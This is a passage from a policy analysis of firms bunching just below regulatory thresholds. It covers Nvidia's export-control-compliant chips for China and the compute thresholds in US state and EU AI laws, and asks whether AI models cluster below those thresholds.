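*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation* also found no bunching at $75 million before the audit rule and some afterwards, but described it as modest. It notes that a small bunch could mean either that complying with the rules costs little or that avoiding them costs a lot, because nobody can observe what it costs a company to hold down its float. Nearly all the bunching came between 2003 and 2009, and it had virtually gone in 2010–15, which fits the finding by Ewens and colleagues that total regulatory costs rose in the first few years after 2002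 and then declined.

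## Chips designed to fit under US export limits

Bunching is easier to study in computer chips than in public floats, because chipmakers publish the speed of the chips they sell. Anyone can compare a chip built to stay under a US export limit with the full-strength version and see what the designer took out. Nvidia's chips for China are the clearest example of bunching in AI policy so far. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* recounts that Nvidia built two generations of them. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that do most AI work.

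### The 2022 rule

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and said it would normally refuse one. It wanted to keep the chips out of weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set thresholds on two running variables, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both.

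One was processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip would reach by doing 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. Officials used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

The other was the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second. Developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips that constantly swap results, so a slow connection leaves chips idle. Traffic between a chip and its own working memory didn't count toward this limit, which became important later.

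Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the rate Heim and Koessler used to calculate their figure for a week's work. Its processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. For China, Nvidia sold the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection of 400 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, which gives it a processing performance of 15,824. Its Chinese version, the H800, had the same processing performance, but Nvidia cut the connection from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

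Nvidia had to get under only one of the two thresholds, so it could choose the one that hurt its customers less. Getting the H100 under the processing threshold would have cut its processing performance by about 70 per cent. Slowing its connection to other chips evidently did much less damage. A year later the government concluded that chips the rule didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted.

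### Density replaces bandwidth

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed as a criterion. It kept the processing measure, now called total processing performance, and added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

The density threshold was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. If Nvidia had cut an H100 into seven, each piece would have had a total processing performance of about 2,260, below the new threshold of 2,400, but would still have needed a licence because it was as dense as the whole chip. If Nvidia had cut it into ten, each piece would have passed, at about 1,582, because density didn't matter below 1,600. The buyer would then have had to connect ten times as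 many chips.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Data-centre chip bound for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Seller may notify the government instead |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Seller may notify the government instead |
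| Any other combination | | No licence under these thresholds |

A seller who used the notification route had to wait 25 days to learn whether the government objected. Chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if they stayed below 4,800.

### The H20

The government announced the new thresholds on October 17, 2023. On November 9, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2.

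The H20 is the most powerful of them. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its 8-bit speed of 296 trillion gives the same result. This puts the H20 within 1.4 per cent of the 2,400 threshold.

The H20 also had to have a density, meaning total processing performance per square millimetre, below 3.2. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives figures of 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100. TweakTown labels them as trillions of operations per chip, but they make sense only as densities. On that reading, both chips have an area of about 815 square millimetres, so the H20 is a full-sized chip with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. With the same performance, a chip smaller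 than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density threshold.

Nvidia also restored the connection to 900 gigabytes a second, because the rule no longer covered its speed. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, from arthurchiao.art, had noted that the revised rule allowed a chip with low computing power and a high transfer rate, and gave the H20, then still a rumour, as the example.

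| Chip | Total processing performance | Connection (gigabytes a second) | Over the 2022 thresholds? | Over the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia said openly that it was designing products to comply with the rules, so there is no need to estimate how many of these chips would have existed without the rules. There are also too few chips to use the estimator that economists applied to French firms.

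### Why the bunch was so tight

All four conditions for a bunch held, and more cleanly than on Rum Row.

A chip over both of the 2022 thresholds lost nearly its whole legal Chinese market, because the US government normally refused a licence. Under the 2023 rule, making the H20 2 per cent faster would have taken it past the 2,400 threshold and into the notification route. So small a gain was hardly worth the risk that the government would object to the sale.

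A chip designer also has almost perfect control over the running variable, whereas a shopkeeper can't be sure of next month's turnover and a captain's ship could drift. Nvidia chose how fast the H20 would run and published the speed rating that officials would use. The 41 per cent cut in cores, by Wccftech's count, is too small to explain the 85 per cent fall in rated 16-bit speed, so Nvidia must also have limited the remaining cores.

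The reduced chip still attracted buyers. By 2025, Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20s worth over $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. That is about $12,300 each.

Finally, officials acted on the published numbers alone, at least until 2025, and Nvidia seems to have valued that certainty. On a die the same size as the H20's, it could have built a chip with about twice the processing performance, just under 4,800, and tried to sell it by the notification route. Instead it stayed under the lower threshold, where it didn't have to notify the government, most likely because a notification gave the government 25 days to refuse.

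Unlike the firms and ships, a chipmaker can sell products on both sides of a limit. A French firm has to be on one side of 50 employees or the other, but Nvidia could sell the H100 in America and the H20 in China at the same time. Staying under the limit in China took some engineering and wasted some silicon, but it didn't restrict Nvidia's growth elsewhere.

### What the H20 was still good at

The H20 was poor for training large models but very good for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. During inference, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Neither version of the rule limited how fast a chip could read from memory.

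The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second from 96 gigabytes of memory, while the H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from 80 gigabytes. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. The H20 can read all of them 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, so the H20 is 19 per cent faster for a single user. Patel and colleagues reported a similar advantage of over 20 per cent, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reported 20 per cent more tokens per second at peak, with 25 per cent less delay between tokens when few users share the chip.

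With many users, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, but it must do about two operations per parameter for each user's token. Arithmetic capacity then becomes the limit, and the H20 has much less of it.

| Users served at once | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 10 | 570 | 480 |
| 40 | 2,110 | 1,910 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 |
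| 300 | 2,110 | 14,140 |

In this simple model, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. Real systems also have to read each user's conversation from memory, which helps the H20, so the crossover would probably come at a higher number of users.

### Did the rule fail?

ChinaTalk calls the H20 a significant gap in the controls. The US government wanted to deny China advanced AI hardware, but Nvidia was selling China a chip that beat the H100 at some of the work AI companies most need to do. *Where the Chips Fall*, a CSIS assessment of the controls from 2022 to 2024, says workarounds were simple because the controls relied on fixed criteria, and describes companies "sliding just under thresholds" while obeying the letter of the law.

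The opposite reading is that the 2023 rule worked, because it was meant to leave buyers with worse chips. It was mainly aimed at training frontier models, and the H20 was much worse for training than the H100. A Chinese company would have needed about 66,800 H20s to match the arithmetic throughput of 10,000 H100s. At $12,300 and 400 watts each, they would have cost about $820 million and drawn 26.7 megawatts, compared with 7 megawatts for the H100s. That many chips would also have been harder to connect.

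Both readings can be right, because the 1.3 million H20s on order matched about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth.

The 2022 version of the rule achieved little because it let companies cut back the less valuable of two features, and regulators then found that the resulting chips trained models almost as well. The 2023 version did make training harder, but it did very little to hold back inference, which has become more important since. Senator Sterling's wider limit at sea would have had the same weakness if half the contact boats had been fast enough that the longer trip made little difference.

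A separate rule was meant to catch buyers who made up for weak chips by using many of them. It restricts the use of American chips in Chinese supercomputers, which it defines as systems that can do 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. (There is an alternative limit for 64-bit operations.) The H20 is rated at 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,550 of them would reach the limit. The Institute for Progress thinks Tencent very likely broke this rule by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model, and that the system on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model probably broke it too. But a seller can't easily check whether a buyer is complying. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned the government that a Chinese operator could start with a system below the limit and quietly enlarge it later.

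### "The very next day"

On December 2, 2023, about three weeks after the first reports of the H20, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience that included chip executives that if they redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). Fierce Sensors also quotes her as saying, "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line." She wanted continuous talks in which the government would explain its aims and companies would respect them. Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidance" and working on compliant products.

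In terms of the four conditions, Raimondo was threatening to take away the safe spot. A redesign is worthwhile only if the chip earns back its development cost before the limit changes. If the limit changed the day after a chip was released, the chip would earn nothing, and companies would stop designing to the limit. They might instead leave a wide margin, as captains did when they doubted that three miles would protect them, or ask permission first.

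This works only if companies believe the threat, and they had little reason to. The government had taken a year to restrict the A800 and H800. It then didn't restrict the H20 until sixteen months after Raimondo's speech, when she was no longer in office. Nvidia had samples of the H20 before she spoke, so the design isn't evidence of whether the company believed her, but it went on to make and sell the chip in very large numbers.

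The government issued both rules without first publishing a proposal for comment, so procedure doesn't explain the delay. Limited money may explain some of it. Raimondo complained in the same speech that the export-control bureau had a budget of $200 million, "the cost of a few fighter jets", and said it had about 100 people working on semiconductors. Nvidia, meanwhile, had made a new version within weeks by disabling parts of a chip it already manufactured. Raimondo also acknowledged that each restriction cost American companies revenue, so any fast response would have met resistance.

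Tightening the limit as soon as a chip appears that was designed to fit under it causes problems even when the government follows through. A company that followed the published numbers could be left with chips it can't sell, and it would have to guess what officials really object to. Raimondo's stated goal, that a chip should contain no "AI special sauce", would be hard for an engineer to apply. Her call for continuous talks looks more practical than her threat, because Nvidia could have learned before it built the chip that memory speed mattered.

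### Licences for named chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China. ECIPE, a European think tank, suggests that DeepSeek's success probably added to the pressure to do so. The H20's specifications hadn't changed and were still under the published thresholds, so this was a designation, much like the agreement between two governments that ended McCoy's career. The restriction lasted about three months, until Nvidia announced in July that the government had promised to grant the licences.

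The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but faster memory, which reads 4.8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. Its processing performance of 15,824 is 6.7 times the H20's and 6.6 times the 2,400 threshold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the chip has nine times more processing power than the controls permit, and the Institute for Progress says almost ten times. Those larger figures fit a comparison with the 1,600 threshold, which applies to dense chips like the H200.

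After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government began to review applications one by one in January 2026, subject to security conditions. The chips are made in Taiwan and shipped to China through the United States, which charges a 25 per cent tariff on them. The government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

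Once a licence and a tariff replaced the near-ban, Nvidia had much less reason to design chips to fit just under the limit. Even if Nvidia paid the whole tariff, an H200 sold for more than about $16,400 would bring in more than a $12,300 H20, before manufacturing costs. Nvidia put its effort into lobbying instead, and AsiaOne reports that the January decision followed months of it by the chief executive, Jensen Huang. But Trump declined to allow the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip made for China. Because officials had discretion over licences, the outcome also depended on who those officials were. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department had pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

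By then the Chinese government was restricting sales more tightly than the American government. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, under Chinese import licences granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Several companies had received about 10,000 each by November, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without explanation that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

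Chinese companies can also rent powerful chips in other countries without importing any. A commenter warned the government about this after the 2022 rule, and in 2023 the government said it shared the concern and was considering a response. Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on remote access through data centres in third countries. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because officials feared that chips sold in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand would end up in China, the rule also extends licence requirements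 to those countries, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

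## Compute thresholds in AI law and the cost of crossing them

Export controls limit the speed of a chip and apply to whoever sells it. AI laws in the European Union and three American states instead apply to a model's developer, based on the number of operations used to train the model. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the three states and 10^25 in the EU.

### Where the lines are

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. A company training or planning to train a model above the threshold had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights (its parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. No model on the market had used that much compute at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition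 Should Too*. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and the first model to pass the threshold, Grok 3, came out the following month. The order therefore never applied to a released model above the threshold, though companies did have to report planned training runs.

State legislators kept the same compute threshold. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced New York's definition of a frontier model with California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

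| Law | What it counts | Who it covers | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Training compute above 10^26 | Companies developing the model | Notice to the government, a report on security, red-team results |
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute above 10^25 | Providers of general-purpose models | Notice to the Commission and a presumption of systemic risk, which brings model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity duties |
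| California SB 53, first line | Training compute above 10^26, including later modifications | Anyone who trains such a model | A short public report on each model, incident reports within 15 days |
| California SB 53, second line | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Developers already over the first line | A published safety framework, risk assessments, regular summaries to the state |
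| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same two lines as California | Same as California, except universities doing academic research | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Same two lines as California | Same as California | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028 |

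The EU threshold is less final than the others. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that a model above 10^25 is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than those. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as test results and number of users. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 therefore has less certainty than Nvidia had when it built the H20.

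### Why legislators chose compute

A regulator who wants to examine dangerous models has to identify them before they do harm. Compute is one of the few things a developer knows about a model in advance, since its capabilities can't be tested until it is trained and its users can't be counted until it is released.

Compute also tracks capability, at least roughly. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting new data fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern they call a scaling law. Particular abilities are harder to predict. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify the models most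 likely to have new abilities, but not to determine what those abilities are.

Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. Large training runs cost many millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies, and the law needs no special exemption for them. A cloud provider that rents out the chips can also check a developer's compute figure without seeing the model.

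Heim and Koessler think these advantages justify using compute as a first filter but for very little else, because some models trained with a lot of compute will be harmless and some trained with less could be dangerous. They think a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the safeguards required should then depend on the test results. A regulator could require some safeguards at the threshold as a precaution, but the developer should be able to drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler judged that the American order and the EU Act mostly used compute in this way.

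Their proposal would also keep the notch small, because a notification and some tests cost a developer much less than a ban or an expensive safeguard.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants a definition based on capabilities, sees no strong technical basis for the current thresholds. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computation when they answer a question, which training compute doesn't include. Erben and colleagues agree that this has weakened the link between compute and capability.

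Better training methods further weaken fixed compute thresholds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which improved algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Three years at that pace would reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 16. A model that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would now take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute to identify the 10 or 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than tying a threshold to a fixed level of capability, which would require regulators to keep updating the number they use.

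### What goes into the count

Developers can measure training compute from the hardware, as in Heim and Koessler's calculation for the A100, or they can work it out from the model, usually by assuming six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

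That is well over the EU threshold and well under the American one. The same model would pass 10^26 only if the developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens. Since the developer chooses both the model's size and the number of training tokens, it can control how close it comes to a threshold about as well as a chip designer can.

Heim and Koessler say the exact method of measurement isn't critical, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable if the regulator only wants to catch the largest models. But for a developer at 9.5 × 10^25, a 6 per cent disagreement about how fast its chips ran would determine whether the law applies.

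Which training counts towards the threshold matters more. SB 53 counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers. New York and Illinois use the same wording. Heim and Koessler want to leave out later training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to measure it again each time. They also thought the difference was small, since fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the original run's compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of.

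A developer that wants to stay under the American line has to leave room for this later training.

| Later training, as a share of the original run | Largest original run that keeps the total at 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| 14 per cent | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| 50 per cent | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| 100 per cent | 5.0 × 10^25 |

Developers now use more reinforcement learning to train models to reason, but few publish how much compute it takes. If it took as much as the original training run, a developer trying to keep the total just under the threshold would limit the original run to half the threshold, and anyone who counted only original runs would miss that the model was close to it. A model can also cross the threshold after release if its developer keeps training it.

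The laws also differ on compute used to produce training data. A recital to the EU Act counts the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, but the state laws don't mention it. A developer that uses 4 × 10^25 operations to generate data and 8 × 10^25 to train on it has used 1.2 × 10^26 by the EU's method, but apparently only 8 × 10^25 by California's. New York's original bill specifically covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision. A distilled model in New York now counts as small if its own training used little compute, however large the model it imitates.

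### When somebody else modifies the model

Many companies fine-tune models that other companies trained, so lawmakers also have to decide when those companies become responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI providers, as a general guide, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. This threshold is relative, like the one-hour rule at sea, because it rises with the compute used to train the original model.

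California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model once the fine-tuning reached a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a company that downloads a very large model and adjusts it slightly seems to fall outside the law.

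A draft amendment in the Illinois General Assembly would have made this explicit, by releasing the original developer from responsibility for an outsider's version and covering the outsider only if it met the definition itself. The final definition omits those sentences.

Because of the words "intends to use", a developer in California becomes a frontier developer, and its duties begin, when it starts a run that it means to take past the threshold, even if it later abandons the run. The EU's duty to notify raises a similar question about timing, and Erben and colleagues suggest that developers should notify when they commit resources to the original run.

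### The second line at $500 million

SB 53 divides frontier developers by revenue, and the two tests together produce four groups.

| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of 10^26 or less | No duties | No duties |
| Compute above 10^26 | Short report on each model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | The same duties, plus a safety framework, risk assessments, regular summaries to the state and an anonymous internal channel for complaints |

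The short report only has to contain the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. The state's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers. An employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, but a smaller developer that ignores its other duties seems to face no fine under the act. The 10^26 threshold is therefore barely a notch for a start-up with little revenue.

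For a company with revenue above $500 million, 10^26 operations is a notch, because all the heavier duties begin there at once. The revenue threshold is a second notch for any developer that already has a frontier model. As with the 2022 chip rule, the heavier duties apply only when both thresholds are crossed, so in principle a developer can stay below whichever is easier to avoid. In practice, a company the size of Google could not realistically bring its revenue below $500 million, so it could only limit its compute. A start-up that has raised enough money for a very large training run could stay under either threshold, but its investors would be unlikely to welcome a cap on sales.

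The law also prevents developers from staying below $500 million by starting a second company, as some French owners did to stay below their own threshold. It adds together the revenue of all affiliates, meaning companies under common control. It uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that crosses the threshold in March doesn't face the heavier duties until the following January.

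The legislature made these notches much smaller while considering the bill. *SB 53* (2025), a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made to address opposition. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to change who the law covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and a dispute over lowering the threshold is now taking place in that process.

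Legislators have also tried to narrow the compute test by adding a minimum cost. SB 1047 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million at market prices, and New York's original bill also had a $100 million minimum. A developer could have stayed outside these rules by stopping just short of $100 million, and as chips became cheaper, it could have gone further and further past 10^26 before reaching that amount. The laws now in force in the three states have no cost test.

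### What crossing costs

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what these duties cost a developer. The Center for Data Innovation calls needless coverage "a compliance tax" but gives no figure.

- In California, a large developer can pay up to $1 million for each violation.
- In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A large developer that operates a frontier model without filing its disclosure statement can also pay $1,000 a day.
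- In Illinois, the limits are the same, and skipping the yearly audit counts as a violation under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.
- In the EU, the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. It can also restrict a model's access to the market.

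For a big company, the EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million in Europe for a violation that might cost it $1 million in California. But the cost of crossing a threshold is the cost of complying plus whatever the developer expects to lose through mistakes, not the maximum fine, since a developer that obeys the law pays no fine. EU providers below the 10^25 threshold also have duties and can be fined for breaching them, so crossing it increases their existing exposure to fines.

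Complying is probably a modest burden for the largest companies. According to SB 53, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets them include the required report in the documents they release with a new model. A developer that sells in Europe will also have met the EU's duties at a tenth of the American threshold, so by the time it reaches 10^26 it should already have evaluated the model and set up a way to report incidents. The EU threshold is therefore likely to be the larger notch for a new company, while the American thresholds matter more to developers that stay out of Europe.

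An invented example illustrates how many developers such a notch might hold back. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, the figure in SB 1047, and each further dollar of compute earns the developer $1.50. Each extra 1 per cent of compute then costs $1 million and brings a net gain of $500,000. If crossing the line costs $3 million, the dominated range is 6 per cent wide and ends at 1.06 × 10^26. If crossing costs $30 million, it ends at 1.6 × 10^26. The ranges would be wider if the last few per cent of compute added less to the model's value. This is quite possible, since a model trained with 5 per cent less compute is only slightly worse.

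Even the wider range may include few developers, because training runs grow in large steps. If a company's largest run used 5 × 10^25 operations last year and it keeps up the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler describe, its next will use 2 × 10^26. It would skip both ranges and have no reason to stop in either. A French firm, by contrast, adds one worker at a time, so at 49 it has to decide whether to hire another. Developers with smaller budgets, whose plans would take them just past the threshold, have the most reason to stop short of it.

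Under the state laws, a company's second frontier model also adds much less to its compliance costs than the first. Training the first makes the company a frontier developer, which needs a safety framework whatever it does next. Keeping the next model under 10^26 would spare the company the report and risk assessments for that model, but not the framework or the disclosure statement. The notch is therefore largest for a company that has never crossed the threshold.

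### The bills in Congress

The federal bills pending in December 2026 could make the notch much larger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

The bills and drafts define their targets in different ways. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, set duties that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors have since revised it. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, used the same 10^26 threshold as California. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Their announcement, the Office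 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), applied these to "frontier models" without giving a numerical threshold.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The developer would lose sales while waiting, and a competitor might release first, which could easily cost more than all the paperwork the state laws require. If Congress applied the approval requirement above a fixed amount of compute, developers would have a much stronger reason to stop just below that amount than any American law gives them now.

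## Whether AI models cluster below the compute thresholds

When compute thresholds were new, critics predicted that developers would find ways to stay under them. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, invoked Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Neither the American executive order nor the EU's AI Act explained in detail how to count operations, and Hooker thought this made the count easy to manipulate. For example, developers often combine several models into one system, and the rules didn't specify whether to add up their compute. If each model counted separately, a powerful system could stay below the threshold, much as the home in Jerusalem counted as two small flats. The executive order also set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological data,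 and a developer could avoid that threshold by changing the mix of data.

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, states the prediction most plainly. Cohere expected that some developers might hold down training compute and improve their models by other means. The company, whose research arm Hooker led, sells AI models, so it had an interest in how governments drew these rules.

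If developers train with less compute to stay under a threshold, as Cohere suggested, the true totals will bunch just below it. If they mostly change what they count, only the reported totals need to bunch, like the headcounts on French tax returns. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a bunching test for AI models, so the evidence consists of outside estimates and a few remarks by people in the industry.

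### The models near each line

In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, listed 33 models that it thought had used at least 10^25 operations. It gave numbers for 25 of them.

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Above 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 |

Epoch's table doesn't show the gap just above 10^25 that we would expect if developers were avoiding the EU threshold. Six of the models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, where a developer would have had the most reason to use slightly less compute. But this is poor evidence that nobody avoided the threshold. Epoch was looking for models above 10^25, so its table omits the ones just below, where any bunch would be. Many of the models also came out before the AI Act became law in 2024.

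Epoch found another 22 models that it believed were under 10^25 FLOP, but it couldn't rule out that they were over. These models aren't evidence of bunching, because Epoch grouped them together only for lack of information, and some may be far from the threshold.

An analyst's judgement can determine which side of the threshold a model falls on. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said that the model had used 40 per cent of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. Epoch instead assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as its predecessor, for which the developer had reported 1.0 × 10^25, and so counted it as over the threshold.

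There is even less sign of clustering just below 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3 as the first model above that threshold and estimates that it used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, well above the line. The only other model in the table above 10^26 was Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch called that estimate speculative and thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The highest estimate below the threshold was 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5.

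California's law came shortly afterwards. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26. They predicted that other major developers would soon cross that threshold. By July 2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

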